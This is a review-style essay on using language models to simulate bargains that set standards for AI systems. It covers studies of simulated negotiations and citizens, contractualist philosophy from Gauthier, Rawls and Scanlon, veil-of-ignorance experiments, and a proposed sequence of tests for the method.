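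Levine and colleagues used aligned models to simulate negotiations. The models' bias towards approved behaviour is a defect if the aim was to forecast what the parties would sign, but it might help if the aim was to find an agreement between reasonable and fully informed people. Even then, a tendency to give answers that raters liked is a poor substitute for a stated ideal, because nobody has checked that the raters preferred mutually beneficial agreements.

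A developer who wants forecasts can't simply switch to a base model. In the same experiments, base models stopped giving usable answers when the prompt lacked a strict format, and they are hard to keep in a role over a long conversation.

### Varied negotiations that all end the same way

In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) tested whole negotiations instead of single decisions. Five simulated parties had 15 turns to negotiate a regulation, such as limits on banks' trading or a plan for rationing electricity in an emergency. On each turn, one party supported, opposed, conceded, made a counterproposal or left, and gave a short reason. Andric told the parties in every prompt that an authority would decide whatever they had not resolved.

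Andric ran 315 of these negotiations with models from four families, with and without the *reasoning* mode in which a model works through a problem privately before answering. All but one ended without agreement. Reasoning did not change that, but it made some of the failed negotiations look much more lifelike. In the electricity case, simulated parties run on DeepSeek V3.2 softened their positions in 93% of negotiations, and all 15 negotiations followed different paths, but none produced an agreement. With GPT-5.2, every party made a counterproposal on every turn of every negotiation.

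The fault is visible only in the outcomes of many runs. A developer who read the DeepSeek transcripts, or measured how much they varied, would probably think the simulation was working.

Agreement was possible in these scenarios. When each party kept short private notes on its own concessions, the others' concessions and the open issues, 141 of 180 negotiations ended in agreement. Giving the parties a ready-made summary of their concessions did not have this effect. Andric also wrote simple programs to play the parties. One that conceded more as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, while one that conceded only after another party had never reached agreement.

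No people negotiated these cases, so there is no human agreement rate to compare with. Andric relies instead on evidence from similar settings. Deadlock is less common than agreement in negotiation experiments, and when US agencies negotiate rules with the affected parties, they reach full consensus about a third of the time. This evidence makes both agreement in almost no runs and the near-universal compromise that some models reached with notes implausible. Andric uses the notes only to show that agreement was possible.

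The definition of agreement was also loose. A negotiation counted as a compromise if at least two of the five parties kept conceding towards the end, so the other three might have rejected the deal. Virtual bargaining requires everyone's consent, so 141 of 180 is probably too high a count of agreements.

These rates reflect the design of a simulation more than the parties in it. In Anantaprayoon and colleagues' experiment, two copies of a model usually agreed even before training, but they had only two sides to reconcile. When simulated parties fail to agree, the reason may only be that they have nowhere to take notes.

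### Simulated citizens and national surveys

The most thorough comparison with real people concerns public opinion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used Korean data to test whether citizens simulated by six language models hold the same opinions as the people they represent, respond to one another, and develop their opinions as a real panel did.

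Jang and colleagues began with 640 fictional profiles balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. They had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions as each person, then compared the answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

| First of the two options | Simulated citizens who chose it | Survey respondents who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before economic growth | 90% | 68% |
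| Use penalties before voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Adapt to climate change before changing energy sources | 97% | 70% |
| Develop renewable energy before recycling technology | 12% | 51% |
| Promote flexible work before raising parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| Expand childcare before improving the curriculum | 79% | 58% |
| Support families with tax cuts before cash | 11% | 56% |
| Ease home loans before reserving housing for families | 98% | 53% |

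The average error is 31 percentage points by question, and 29 points when Jang and colleagues compared each demographic group separately. Guessing 50% every time would have missed the eight national figures by only about 9 points on average.

The simulated answers were too uniform. Nearly every simulated citizen wanted easier home loans, while the public was almost evenly divided. This may be because a model asked for a single answer picks the most likely one for the profile it is given. If 55% of a group favours an option, every simulated member may choose it. But the errors were about as large when the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness.

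This kind of exaggeration would not change the direction of the differences between groups, but the simulated citizens often got the direction wrong. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between groups, such as whether older people favour penalties more than younger people do. The simulated citizens matched the direction of the real difference in 49 cases, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. They did no better when the real difference was larger than 5 points, with 14 matches and 19 reversals.

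GPT-6-sol missed by 41 points with no profile and by 30 points when given age, sex, education and region. Adding the life stories didn't reduce the error further, leaving it at 31 points. The other five models missed by 23 to 31 points, and none got the direction right in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons.

The survey respondents had ranked their choices from longer lists, and Jang and colleagues converted these into two options. This could have created an artificial gap between simulated and real answers, so they also gave the simulated citizens the original questionnaire. The error was still 31 points on the seven questions they could compare. Two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same first and second answers almost half the time, while two real people did so 4% to 8% of the time.

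These errors would affect the inputs to a virtual bargain. In the lottery questions about the AI tutor, Nash's rule switched to standard A once the pupils' answer for it rose from 33% to above 52%. If the school asked simulated pupils those questions and their answer was 29 points too high, the tutor would pass on everything the real pupils wrote. Survey percentages and utilities are different quantities, so this shows only that errors this large could change the outcome.

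### Changing one's mind without hearing anyone

Jang and colleagues then put the simulated citizens in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each spoke once in each of three rounds, and the researchers asked them privately for their opinions before the discussion and after each round. Other language models rated the discussions as respectful and increasingly responsive. Between 41% and 50% of the agents changed sides, depending on which model simulated them.

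To find out whether the discussion had caused this, Jang and colleagues ran the same agents again but showed each one only its own earlier statements. Between 39% and 44% still changed sides, and in five of the six models the rooms ended with almost the same balance of opinion as when agents could see one another's statements. On environmental priorities, an average of 5.7 out of six GPT-6-sol agents ended up on the same side in both conditions. The agents' starting positions also mattered little. On six of the seven questions that the researchers could test in balanced rooms, rooms that began unanimously on one side ended with a similar balance of opinion to rooms that began unanimously on the other.

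Asking the agents the same question again without letting them speak changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the rooms fairly evenly divided. So something about producing arguments moved the agents, though the other agents' arguments mostly did not. The clearest exception was the choice between penalties and voluntary efforts, the one question that divided GPT-6-sol's citizens, where discussion shifted the final balance by about half an agent per room.

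When Jang and colleagues added one line reminding each agent of its own survey answer before its first statement, far fewer agents changed sides. The share fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol, and to between 1% and 15% for the other models. Judges scored discussions in which nobody changed sides at least as high for reasoning, respect and responsiveness as those in which about half did, so the quality of a transcript doesn't show whether the agents took each other's arguments into account.

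This matters for simulations in which a separate agent speaks for each party. If a simulated manager gives up a demand, the developer will want to know whether the staff's arguments caused it. The agent might also have given up the demand after talking to itself, and a one-line reminder of its position might have prevented this.

### A test against a real deliberation

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of discussion. They later released the individual records from the first survey, which Jang and colleagues used to imitate real people.

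For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from these records, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. They chose the records to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of finishing the reactors, among those who took a side.

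| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After the same rounds without seeing others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

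The real panel ended in favour of finishing the reactors, while the agents ended against it in every model. Reading the summaries lowered the agents' support in five of the six models, although support in the real panel rose slightly. After discussion, the closest model, GPT-4.1-mini, was still 10 points from the real result. A forecast that the panel's initial split would not change would have been off by about 2 points.

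The percentages in the first row are stable, even though the undecided share of the real panel fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% by the end. When the agents could reserve judgment, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model.

The agents were much better at ordering groups by their level of support here than in the national surveys. Of the 21 pairs of groups whose real opinions differed by more than 5 points, the models put between 17 and 21 in the right order. The profiles now included party, which is probably a better guide to opinions on nuclear power than sex or region is to opinions on housing loans. The models' estimates of support within each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

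Jang and colleagues also told the agents which side their real counterparts had taken in the first survey. This brought most of the final results closer to the panel's, but mainly because the agents ended on the side they were given. The models already contained information about the real panel's decision, so the researchers repeated the experiment with an invented name for the plant. This time the agents came no more than 2 points closer to the panel, and with three models they moved further away.

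In a final test, each agent read an argument against its current position, presented in four ways. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument appeared as their own previous statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. Jang and colleagues did not repeat this test with people, who may also trust their peers less than experts. But a simulated negotiator that gives so little weight to other participants may respond poorly to an offer from the other side.

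The comparison with the real panel is demanding, because the citizens spent three days with experts and moderators, while the agents had two short summaries and three statements each. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes. Reasoning did not fix the problems in Andric's negotiations, but nobody has shown that it would fail here too. The six models include recent ones, so their age doesn't explain the results.

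### Interviews and digital twins

The most encouraging evidence comes from agents built on much more information about each person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting agents gave the same answers as the people interviewed on about 69% of questions from a long-running US social survey. When those people answered the questions again two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their answers, so the agents were about 85% as accurate as the people's own second answers. For short economic games, which are closer to bargaining, the corresponding figure was a correlation of 0.66.

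Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) obtained weaker results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. A *digital twin* here is a language model that receives a large record of one person's earlier answers and then answers new questions as that person. Across 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was about 0.2 on average, and the twins' answers varied less. The detailed records helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer or the population average.

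These results differ partly because the researchers measured success differently. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, a model that always gives that answer will match 80% of them without identifying who disagrees. A correlation across people measures only how well the model predicts the differences between them. A bargain between a particular manager and a particular team depends on knowing those differences.

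The questions also differed. A two-hour conversation about someone's life touches on many of the subjects in a general social survey, such as family, religion and politics, whereas the mega-study asked its twins about many new situations. Setting a standard for an AI system would also be new to most people, so the twins' results may be the better guide to how well such agents would do in a virtual bargain.

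The life stories in the Korean profiles were fictional, so unlike the interviews, they could not contain a real person's reasons for an unusual opinion. The Shin-Kori agents were based on real people, but the models were given only five facts about each. An office could do better by interviewing its seven members, although with so few people it could also ask them directly what they would accept. The interviews would be most useful afterwards, for the many small cases that nobody has time to discuss.

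Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated discussions to bring out arguments. Their agents gave varied reasons for both sides, and the number of distinct reasons almost doubled over three rounds. A school could use such a discussion to find objections to an AI tutor that its staff had missed, and then ask real pupils which of those objections matter to them. The surveys recorded opinions but not reasons, so we don't know whether real groups would raise the same arguments.

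### Deliberation is a different task from bargaining

Members of the Shin-Kori panel listened, talked and then gave their opinions separately. They did not have to agree, so the organizers could report a majority even though two-fifths of those who took a side disagreed with it. The parties to a bargain do have to agree, but they can do so without changing their opinions, because each prefers the deal to its fallback. For example, staff who dislike having to report delays might accept the requirement in return for privacy. An agent that can't reproduce how people change their minds might therefore still predict what they would trade.

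The errors about people's starting opinions are the more serious problem for virtual bargaining, because every version of the method needs to know what the parties want. The finding that agents hardly respond to one another matters more for designs with a separate agent for each party than for the design of Levine and colleagues, whose prompts have one model reason through the whole negotiation. But a single model that plays every party can make them all agree without giving any of them an independent chance to refuse.

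The laboratory bargains are the right kind of task, but in them two strangers divide a small sum of money in a few minutes. Shapira and colleagues come closest to testing language models on human bargaining, and they also used games about money. No published study appears to compare a simulated negotiation over a standard for an AI system with a real negotiation between the people the standard would affect. Good results on surveys or economic games can't replace that comparison, since a model may correctly predict what people think about taxes, or how they divide a prize, and still be wrong about what they would accept from an assistant that reads their messages.

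## Can an agreement nobody made justify a standard?

Suppose a developer could predict exactly what standard the manager and her staff would agree to for their office assistant. The assistant follows that standard, and one employee complains. The developer tells the employee that he would have agreed to it, and the employee objects that he never actually agreed.

### Hypothetical contracts

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against Rawls in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know what it was worth, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A buyer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday just because the man would have accepted that price on Monday.

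An imagined agreement can still be evidence of what is fair. In another of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker notice halfway through a hand that a card is missing from the deck. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because she expects to win. He could fairly tell her that she would have agreed to throw in the hand if they had discussed this before the cards were dealt. He means that his proposal is so clearly fair that only someone who had already seen good cards would object, and he isn't accusing her of breaking a promise.

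Imagined consent can also be evidence of what a particular person wants. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would almost certainly agree, but can't rely on that guess once the patient wakes up and refuses. Similarly, the office assistant could act on a prediction of what an employee would agree to when it can't reach him. Once he objects, the developer has to argue instead that the terms are fair to him.

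Whether an imagined agreement shows that terms are fair depends on the conditions in which we imagine people making it. A starving man would agree to almost anything, so his agreement shows only that he prefers the terms to starving.

### Three accounts of a fair agreement

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier imagines bargainers who know who they are and want the best deal for themselves. Each party measures its concession as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and they choose the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible. This amounts to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, extended to several parties. For Gauthier, the agreement has authority because everyone benefits from it, given where they started.

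Rawls puts the parties behind the veil of ignorance, so nobody can favour their own position. He thought they would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* applies to AI. The first is that everyone has an equal right to basic liberties. The second is that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair conditions and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

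T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. The parties know their positions but also want terms they can justify to one another. Scanlon weighs each person's objection to a principle against the objections other individuals would have to the alternatives. In general, small benefits to many different people don't together outweigh one person's serious complaint.

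The three accounts can lead to different standards for the same system. Suppose an AI writing assistant can reproduce published short stories. The table gives invented figures, on a common scale, for how much each of three groups gains compared with an assistant that can't. The little-known authors are the poorest group.

| Standard for the assistant | Company | Bestselling author | Little-known author |
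|---|---|---|---|
| Use any story and pay its author for each use | 50 | 40 | 12 |
| Use any story and pay most of the fees to low earners | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| Use a story only with its author's permission | 15 | 25 | 8 |

Gauthier's bargainers would choose payment for each use if they had to pick one standard. That standard gives the little-known author 60% of his best possible gain and the others 100% of theirs. The second standard would give the bestselling author only 40% of hers, and the third would give the company only 30% of its best possible gain.

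People behind the veil who wanted to protect the worst-off would choose the second standard, because it does the most for the little-known author. But if they thought control over one's own writing was a basic liberty, they would put that liberty first and require permission. Rawls also designed his principles for the main institutions of society, and scholars disagree about whether private companies are among them.

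Scanlon's test gives a reason to require permission even if control isn't a basic liberty. An author who wrote about the death of her child could object to a machine retelling the story on request, and a fee wouldn't resolve her objection. The company could object to losing revenue, but that seems a weaker complaint. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) similarly propose that even if most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, copyright holders could have a veto, which Scanlon's theory might justify as a form of mutual respect. They add that everyone might prefer such a veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks, so the accounts need not always disagree.

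A developer who reports that "the parties would agree" to a standard therefore has to say which kind of agreement they mean. The alignment proposal's working aim is mutual benefit, which is closest to Gauthier's view, although Levine and colleagues also mention, as an alternative, principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

### Rawls's objection to threat advantage

Rawls thought that bargaining from people's actual positions could not define justice, because the result depends on who can threaten whom. He discussed the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's example of a pianist and a trumpeter who live in adjoining rooms and disturb each other when they play at the same time. The trumpeter would rather have both of them play than neither, while the pianist would prefer silence. This gives the trumpeter an advantage if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives him about 60% of the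 evenings. Rawls objected that tolerating noise is no reason to deserve more time.

The same problem could arise with the writing assistant. Suppose the company has already copied the stories and will keep using them without payment unless the parties agree on a standard. If continuing gives the company 60 and leaves both authors worse off than before, the company will reject every standard in the table. A correct forecast would be that copying continues without payment.

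Gauthier answers that no party may bring to the bargain an advantage it gained by making others worse off than they would have been if that party had been absent. Free copying takes away sales that the authors would have made without the company, so the company can't use it as its fallback. The parties then bargain from the gains in the table, and the result is again payment for each use. This rule also gives the alignment proposal a way to tell threats from refusals. By Gauthier's test, the school threatens its pupils if it blocks tools they already use, but not if it declines to buy a tutor.

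Gauthier defends this limit by appealing to self-interest as well as fairness. An agreement that rests on coercion will last only as long as the coercion does. In his parable, masters offer to stop beating their slaves if the slaves promise to go on serving them voluntarily. Once the beatings stop, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise.

This is a good answer to threats, but it doesn't remove other inequalities. An employer who didn't cause a worker's poverty can still profit from it. Rawls would say that the bestselling author's larger share partly reflects talent and luck that she did nothing to earn. Gauthier's argument from stability is weaker when one party is so powerful that it never needs the others' willing cooperation, as a company that controls a widely used AI system might be.

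Public opinion doesn't settle the dispute either. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues found that people's moral judgments about negotiations tend to follow bargaining power. A US government research repository lists a preprint of that work, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, along with five related experiments with 3,025 Americans. In these experiments, one of two people could do something unpleasant that would benefit both. Participants thought it less acceptable for the weaker party to refuse, or to ask the other to do it, than for the stronger party.

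Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, report the opposite tendency. They asked people about two scenarios with "rational" outcomes. In one, over 80% thought the outcome that Nash's theory recommends was immoral, and in the other, a plurality did. They discuss Nash's bargaining solutions and Nash equilibria together, although the two are different, so the result is better evidence against equating rational with moral than against Nash's product in particular. The two sets of findings suggest that people often accept the effects of power within a negotiation but not every outcome that power can produce. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, conclude that a full theory of moral thinking has to address whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just, as well as what people would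 agree to given their alternatives.

### Choosing a principle behind the veil

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know their own position. Rawls expected them to protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximize the total, because each person would have an equal chance of being anyone. In the table above, Harsanyi's reasoning leads to payment for each use, with a total of 102, and Rawls's leads to the second standard, with a total of 71.

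Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested this with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four players who earned money by harvesting trees, some in dense fields and some in sparse ones. The participant chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who already had the best fields. Some participants knew their own field before choosing. The others chose behind the veil and learned their field only afterwards.

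After the round, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new random position and asked which principle they would choose now. The researchers were most interested in participants whose first choice had helped them but would no longer do so in their new position. The table shows how the veil changed both the odds of choosing the principle that helps the disadvantaged and the odds that these participants would keep their first choice.

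| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds of helping the disadvantaged | Odds of standing by the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high | 8.6 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a real-time game | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times | No clear difference |
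| 5 | 235 | The labels were only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the disadvantaged, odds 2.6 times as high behind the veil would mean that 72% did so there. The first study probably overestimates the effect, since its margin of error runs from 2.7 to 37.6 and the two largest studies found much smaller effects.

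In the second study, 66% of the participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil stood by this choice when it no longer suited them, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their field. The veil made no such difference among participants who had chosen to collect the most trees: 29% of those behind the veil stood by their choice, as did 33% of those who had known their field. These results give some support to Rawls's argument that people would continue to endorse fair principles after the veil was lifted. But the second choice was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by standing by a principle.

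The veil also made people more likely to mention fairness when they explained their choices. Among participants behind the veil in the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for politics. Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that the veil makes people think about fairness, not just about avoiding the worst field. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason.

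The experiment shows that a simple procedure can make people less partial when they choose a principle for an AI system. It doesn't show that they would reach the same agreement by bargaining. Each participant chose alone, from only two principles, and both principles left some players without help. If the fallback is no assistant, somebody gains nothing under each principle, so the product of gains is zero for both and Nash's rule can't choose between them. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing more principles, including one that maximises the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which people favoured in earlier experiments on income distribution. They also want to compare cultures and more realistic uses of AI.

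Another question for later research is how much the veil should hide. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies of self-driving cars that used two versions of the veil and revealed personal information to participants in stages. This kind of design can help separate the effect of not knowing one's own position from the effect of knowing little about the situation.

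### Agreed norms instead of added-up preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar position by criticizing the usual alternative, adding up everyone's preferences. The theoretical basis for adding them up is Harsanyi's result about weighted sums of utilities. Developers often do something similar when they pool feedback from many people. Researchers have shown that this pooling is equivalent to the Borda rule, which the food charity in Pittsburgh used deliberately.

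Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the preferences people report are often not what a developer should care about. Somebody who says they would enjoy free copies of a story hasn't said that copying is right. If most of the people who rate a model's answers don't notice a certain kind of insult, training on their combined ratings will teach the model to produce it. Some preferences are also incomplete. A person may be unable to rank two careers or two ways of life, and comparing such things between people is harder still.

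A single system that tried to compute the best outcome for all of humanity also faces practical objections. It would probably be much less efficient than many separate systems, and building it would go against the interests of every developer able to do so. The attempt would also concentrate a great deal of power in whoever ran it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose different norms for different AI systems, based on what people with conflicting interests could agree to. A general assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant, such as helping a user think through a choice between careers without pretending to know which is best, and refusing to harm somebody else on the user's behalf.

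These arguments support agreement on norms, but some of them also count against computing a bargain. Nash's rule needs complete utilities, so it has the same trouble with preferences that people haven't formed. It also relies on reported preferences, which may not reflect what matters. And if, as the feasibility argument holds, norms must be acceptable to powerful developers because only they can build the systems, then the bargain reflects their power and Rawls's objection applies again.

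Gabriel and Keeling (2025) give a moral reason to align AI systems with principles rather than preferences. They argue that an AI system's behaviour has to be justifiable to the people it affects, who may disagree widely about what is valuable. They therefore want the principles to come from a process that treats everyone's claims fairly. This makes the fairness of the process more important than an accurate forecast of its result.

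Mullen and Bauman describe evidence that people often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject if they think the procedure was fair. The usual criteria for fairness are that the procedure is unbiased, consistent and accurate, and that people can correct its mistakes and have their say. A simulated bargain might meet most of these, but an employee who learns that a model simulated his side has not had his say. To give him a say, the developer would have to ask him, or at least let him challenge the result.

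### Objections from the 2026 commentaries

Several commentaries on the psychological theory raise moral objections to bargaining. Levine, Chater and colleagues are willing to revise the theory in response, but some objections require larger revisions than others.

Gabriel and Franklin want the theory to centre on impartial deliberation when people use it to choose principles for AI. Levine and colleagues can accept much of this, since they already count Rawls's and Scanlon's theories as forms of contractualism and have suggested that people sometimes reason behind a veil of ignorance. However, a company with a strong bargaining position may see no reason to follow principles chosen by people who ignored that position, whereas parties who bargain for their own benefit have a reason to keep the agreement. One compromise would be to choose the main limits impartially and bargain over the details.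 The AI tutor's duty to report signs of danger would then be fixed, but the school and the parents could still negotiate how often it reports progress.

Another commentary argues that the theory leaves out what is most distinctive about morality. People experience moral duties as imposed on them from outside, and don't feel free to change or ignore them as they could the terms of a deal. The participants who rejected every offer in the first Hank study may have felt this way. Levine and colleagues' original account of stored rules offers a reply, which is that a person can inherit a rule from their culture and feel bound by it without knowing that it once solved a bargaining problem. This could explain the feeling, but it doesn't show the feeling is mistaken. If some duties don't depend on agreement, an AI system that reopened them whenever the stakes were high enough would go wrong, even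 if it predicted everybody's consent correctly.

A third commentary notes that people sometimes condemn exchanges that everyone involved agreed to. It suggests that observers may weigh the costs and benefits themselves, or may put moral norms first. Suppose an employee agrees to let the office assistant record all her conversations for a monthly bonus. She and the manager both benefit, but her colleagues may object because they will find it harder to refuse the same offer. Levine and colleagues can handle this case by counting the colleagues as parties and bargaining over the policy instead of the single deal. That answer doesn't cover observers who lose nothing but still think the deal is degrading. Giving them a veto would let anyone's disapproval block an agreement, while ignoring them would assume that consent is enough, which is the point in dispute.

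## How could the method be tested before it governs an AI system?

Experiments can show whether a method predicts the agreements that real parties reach, whether people accept the results, and how easily a developer's choices change those results. They cannot settle whether consent is enough to make a standard right. Nobody appears to have published a full sequence of such tests for virtual bargaining. The four stages in the table and the results that would count as failure are therefore proposals, though some of the methods come from published studies.

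| Stage | Measure | Baseline | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test on finished negotiations | Error on each term, and on whether the parties agreed at all | No change, or the midpoint of the opening positions | The method does not beat the better baseline |
| Trial with new negotiations | Match with the negotiated terms, each party's gain, acceptance in a blind vote | Status quo, average position, ordinary vote | A baseline does as well, or a party ends up below its fallback in more than 5% of groups |
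| Stress tests | How often the standard changes, and who benefits | Repeated runs with identical inputs | Irrelevant changes alter the standard more often than repetition does, or lying pays |
| Limited use | Rejections, successful appeals, serious errors | Human decisions in similar cases | Appeals succeed more often than against human decisions, or errors fall mainly on one party |

The 5% limit is a judgment, and a hospital might want a lower one. The developer should set its limits before seeing any results. If it adjusts the method after a failure, it needs new cases for the next test.

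### Predicting negotiations that have already ended

A developer can back-test the method by giving it the positions that parties held before past negotiations and comparing its predictions with the outcomes. Suppose a union asked for 30 days' notice of changes to a hospital's AI scheduling system, the hospital offered 4, and they settled on 14. If the method predicted 12 days, it would be off by two, while the midpoint between the two positions, 17 days, would be off by three. The method has to be more accurate than the midpoint over many negotiations, by more than chance would explain. The sample must include talks that failed, because a method that always predicts agreement would look good if it were tested only on signed contracts.

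A language model's training data may also include the outcome. Jang and colleagues had this problem with the Korean nuclear panel and gave the plant an invented name, but a model can still recognize a distinctive dispute without its name. Negotiations that ended after the model's training cutoff, or whose terms the parties kept confidential, are safer test cases. The developer can also compare accuracy on older and newer cases, since a sharp drop on the newer ones would suggest that the model had relied on memorized outcomes. The parties' positions should come from documents dated before the talks, because people who describe their demands afterwards may adjust them to fit the result.

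*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* addresses a different question from a back-test of virtual bargaining, despite its title. Its data are position papers from an exercise in which participants played countries at a climate negotiation. GPT-5.2 read the papers, listed what each party wanted and could do, scored each party's support for each goal, and worked out which actions would serve which goals. This produced games with 22 players and 45 goals, in which pairs of players make binding commitments over about 200 rounds.

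The benchmark scores a bargaining program by the players' total gain over a game without negotiation. On five of the benchmark's games, the best of three simple programs gained about 27 points. The worst did about 83 points worse than no negotiation, though with a wide margin of error. It assumed that each player would eventually get everything it wanted, so it had little reason to accept deals with any drawback. In artificially generated games, the best program depended on how the payoffs were arranged.

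A developer could use the benchmark to test whether a program finds mutual gains once it knows everyone's preferences. For small games, the researchers can compute exactly how self-interested players would do under the same rules, so errors are easy to measure. But the benchmark doesn't compare programs' results with the agreements that role-players reached, so it can't show whether a program predicts what people would agree to. The preferences are also GPT-5.2's interpretation of the papers. When the researchers repeated the conversion five times, the lists of goals had an average similarity of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical. The total can also be high even when one party loses.

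A similar exercise could be a real back-test if the organizers asked the players to score the goals themselves beforehand and recorded what they finally agreed on.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) comes closer to a back-test. Legal experts reconstructed how mediation had gone in 20 real disputes, and a system running on DeepSeek-V3 simulated mediation from the same case descriptions. Experts then compared the two versions on 18 points. They found no clear difference on most points and preferred the simulation on some. However, a simulated mediation can read better than the real one and still end in a settlement that the parties would have refused, so a back-test has to score the terms of the settlement.

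The test also has to score whether the simulated parties agreed at all, which is not always obvious from a transcript. Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *Finding Common Ground* that language models can reliably detect agreement in simulated meetings of experts. A developer could use such a detector to sort transcripts and have people check a sample. The detector would need a strict definition of agreement, because in Andric's simulations an outcome counted as a compromise even when only two of five parties kept conceding.

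### A trial with new negotiations

A back-test relies on whatever the parties happened to write down, whereas researchers running a new trial can ask for the information they need. Suppose several schools are about to adopt the AI tutor. At each school, researchers pick four staff members, four pupils and four parents at random.

1. All twelve say privately how they value the possible standards and what they expect to happen without an agreement.
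2. The researchers compute or simulate the bargain and give the predicted standard to an outsider, who keeps it sealed.
3. Six of the twelve, two from each party, negotiate a standard without seeing the prediction.
4. The researchers compare the two standards term by term and calculate each party's gain under both.
5. The other six say whether they would accept each standard, without knowing where either came from.

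The negotiators can't vote in the last step because they would recognize their own agreement. An editor should also give both standards the same format and a similar length, so that style doesn't reveal the source. The six voters judge three more standards in the same way: the school's current practice, the average of what the twelve people asked for, and the winner of an ordinary vote. If they accept the average as often as the predicted standard, the simulation has not improved on averaging.

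A test should check each party's gain separately, because a prediction can match nine terms out of ten and get the most important one wrong, such as whether teachers see personal remarks. Group totals can also mislead. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated groups reproduced the overall pattern of cooperation in a repeated game, but the agents varied less than people do and used different rules to decide when to cooperate. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) recommends measuring how agents bargain as well as what they achieve. According to a summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), people and language models in that study earned similar totals, but the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

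The researchers have good reason to hide where the standards came from. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 people played economic games and were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that their opponent was a language model. A blind vote keeps this reaction out of the comparison, but it will matter once the tutor is in use, because pupils and parents should know how the school arrived at its standard. The researchers should therefore reveal the source after the blind vote and ask again. Acceptance may well fall. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

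### How many groups the trial needs

Suppose that a school counts as accepting a standard only if all six voters accept it, and that the researchers want to tell 70% acceptance from 50%. The simplest design puts schools into two arms, which vote on different standards. With a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does, each arm needs

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93 schools.

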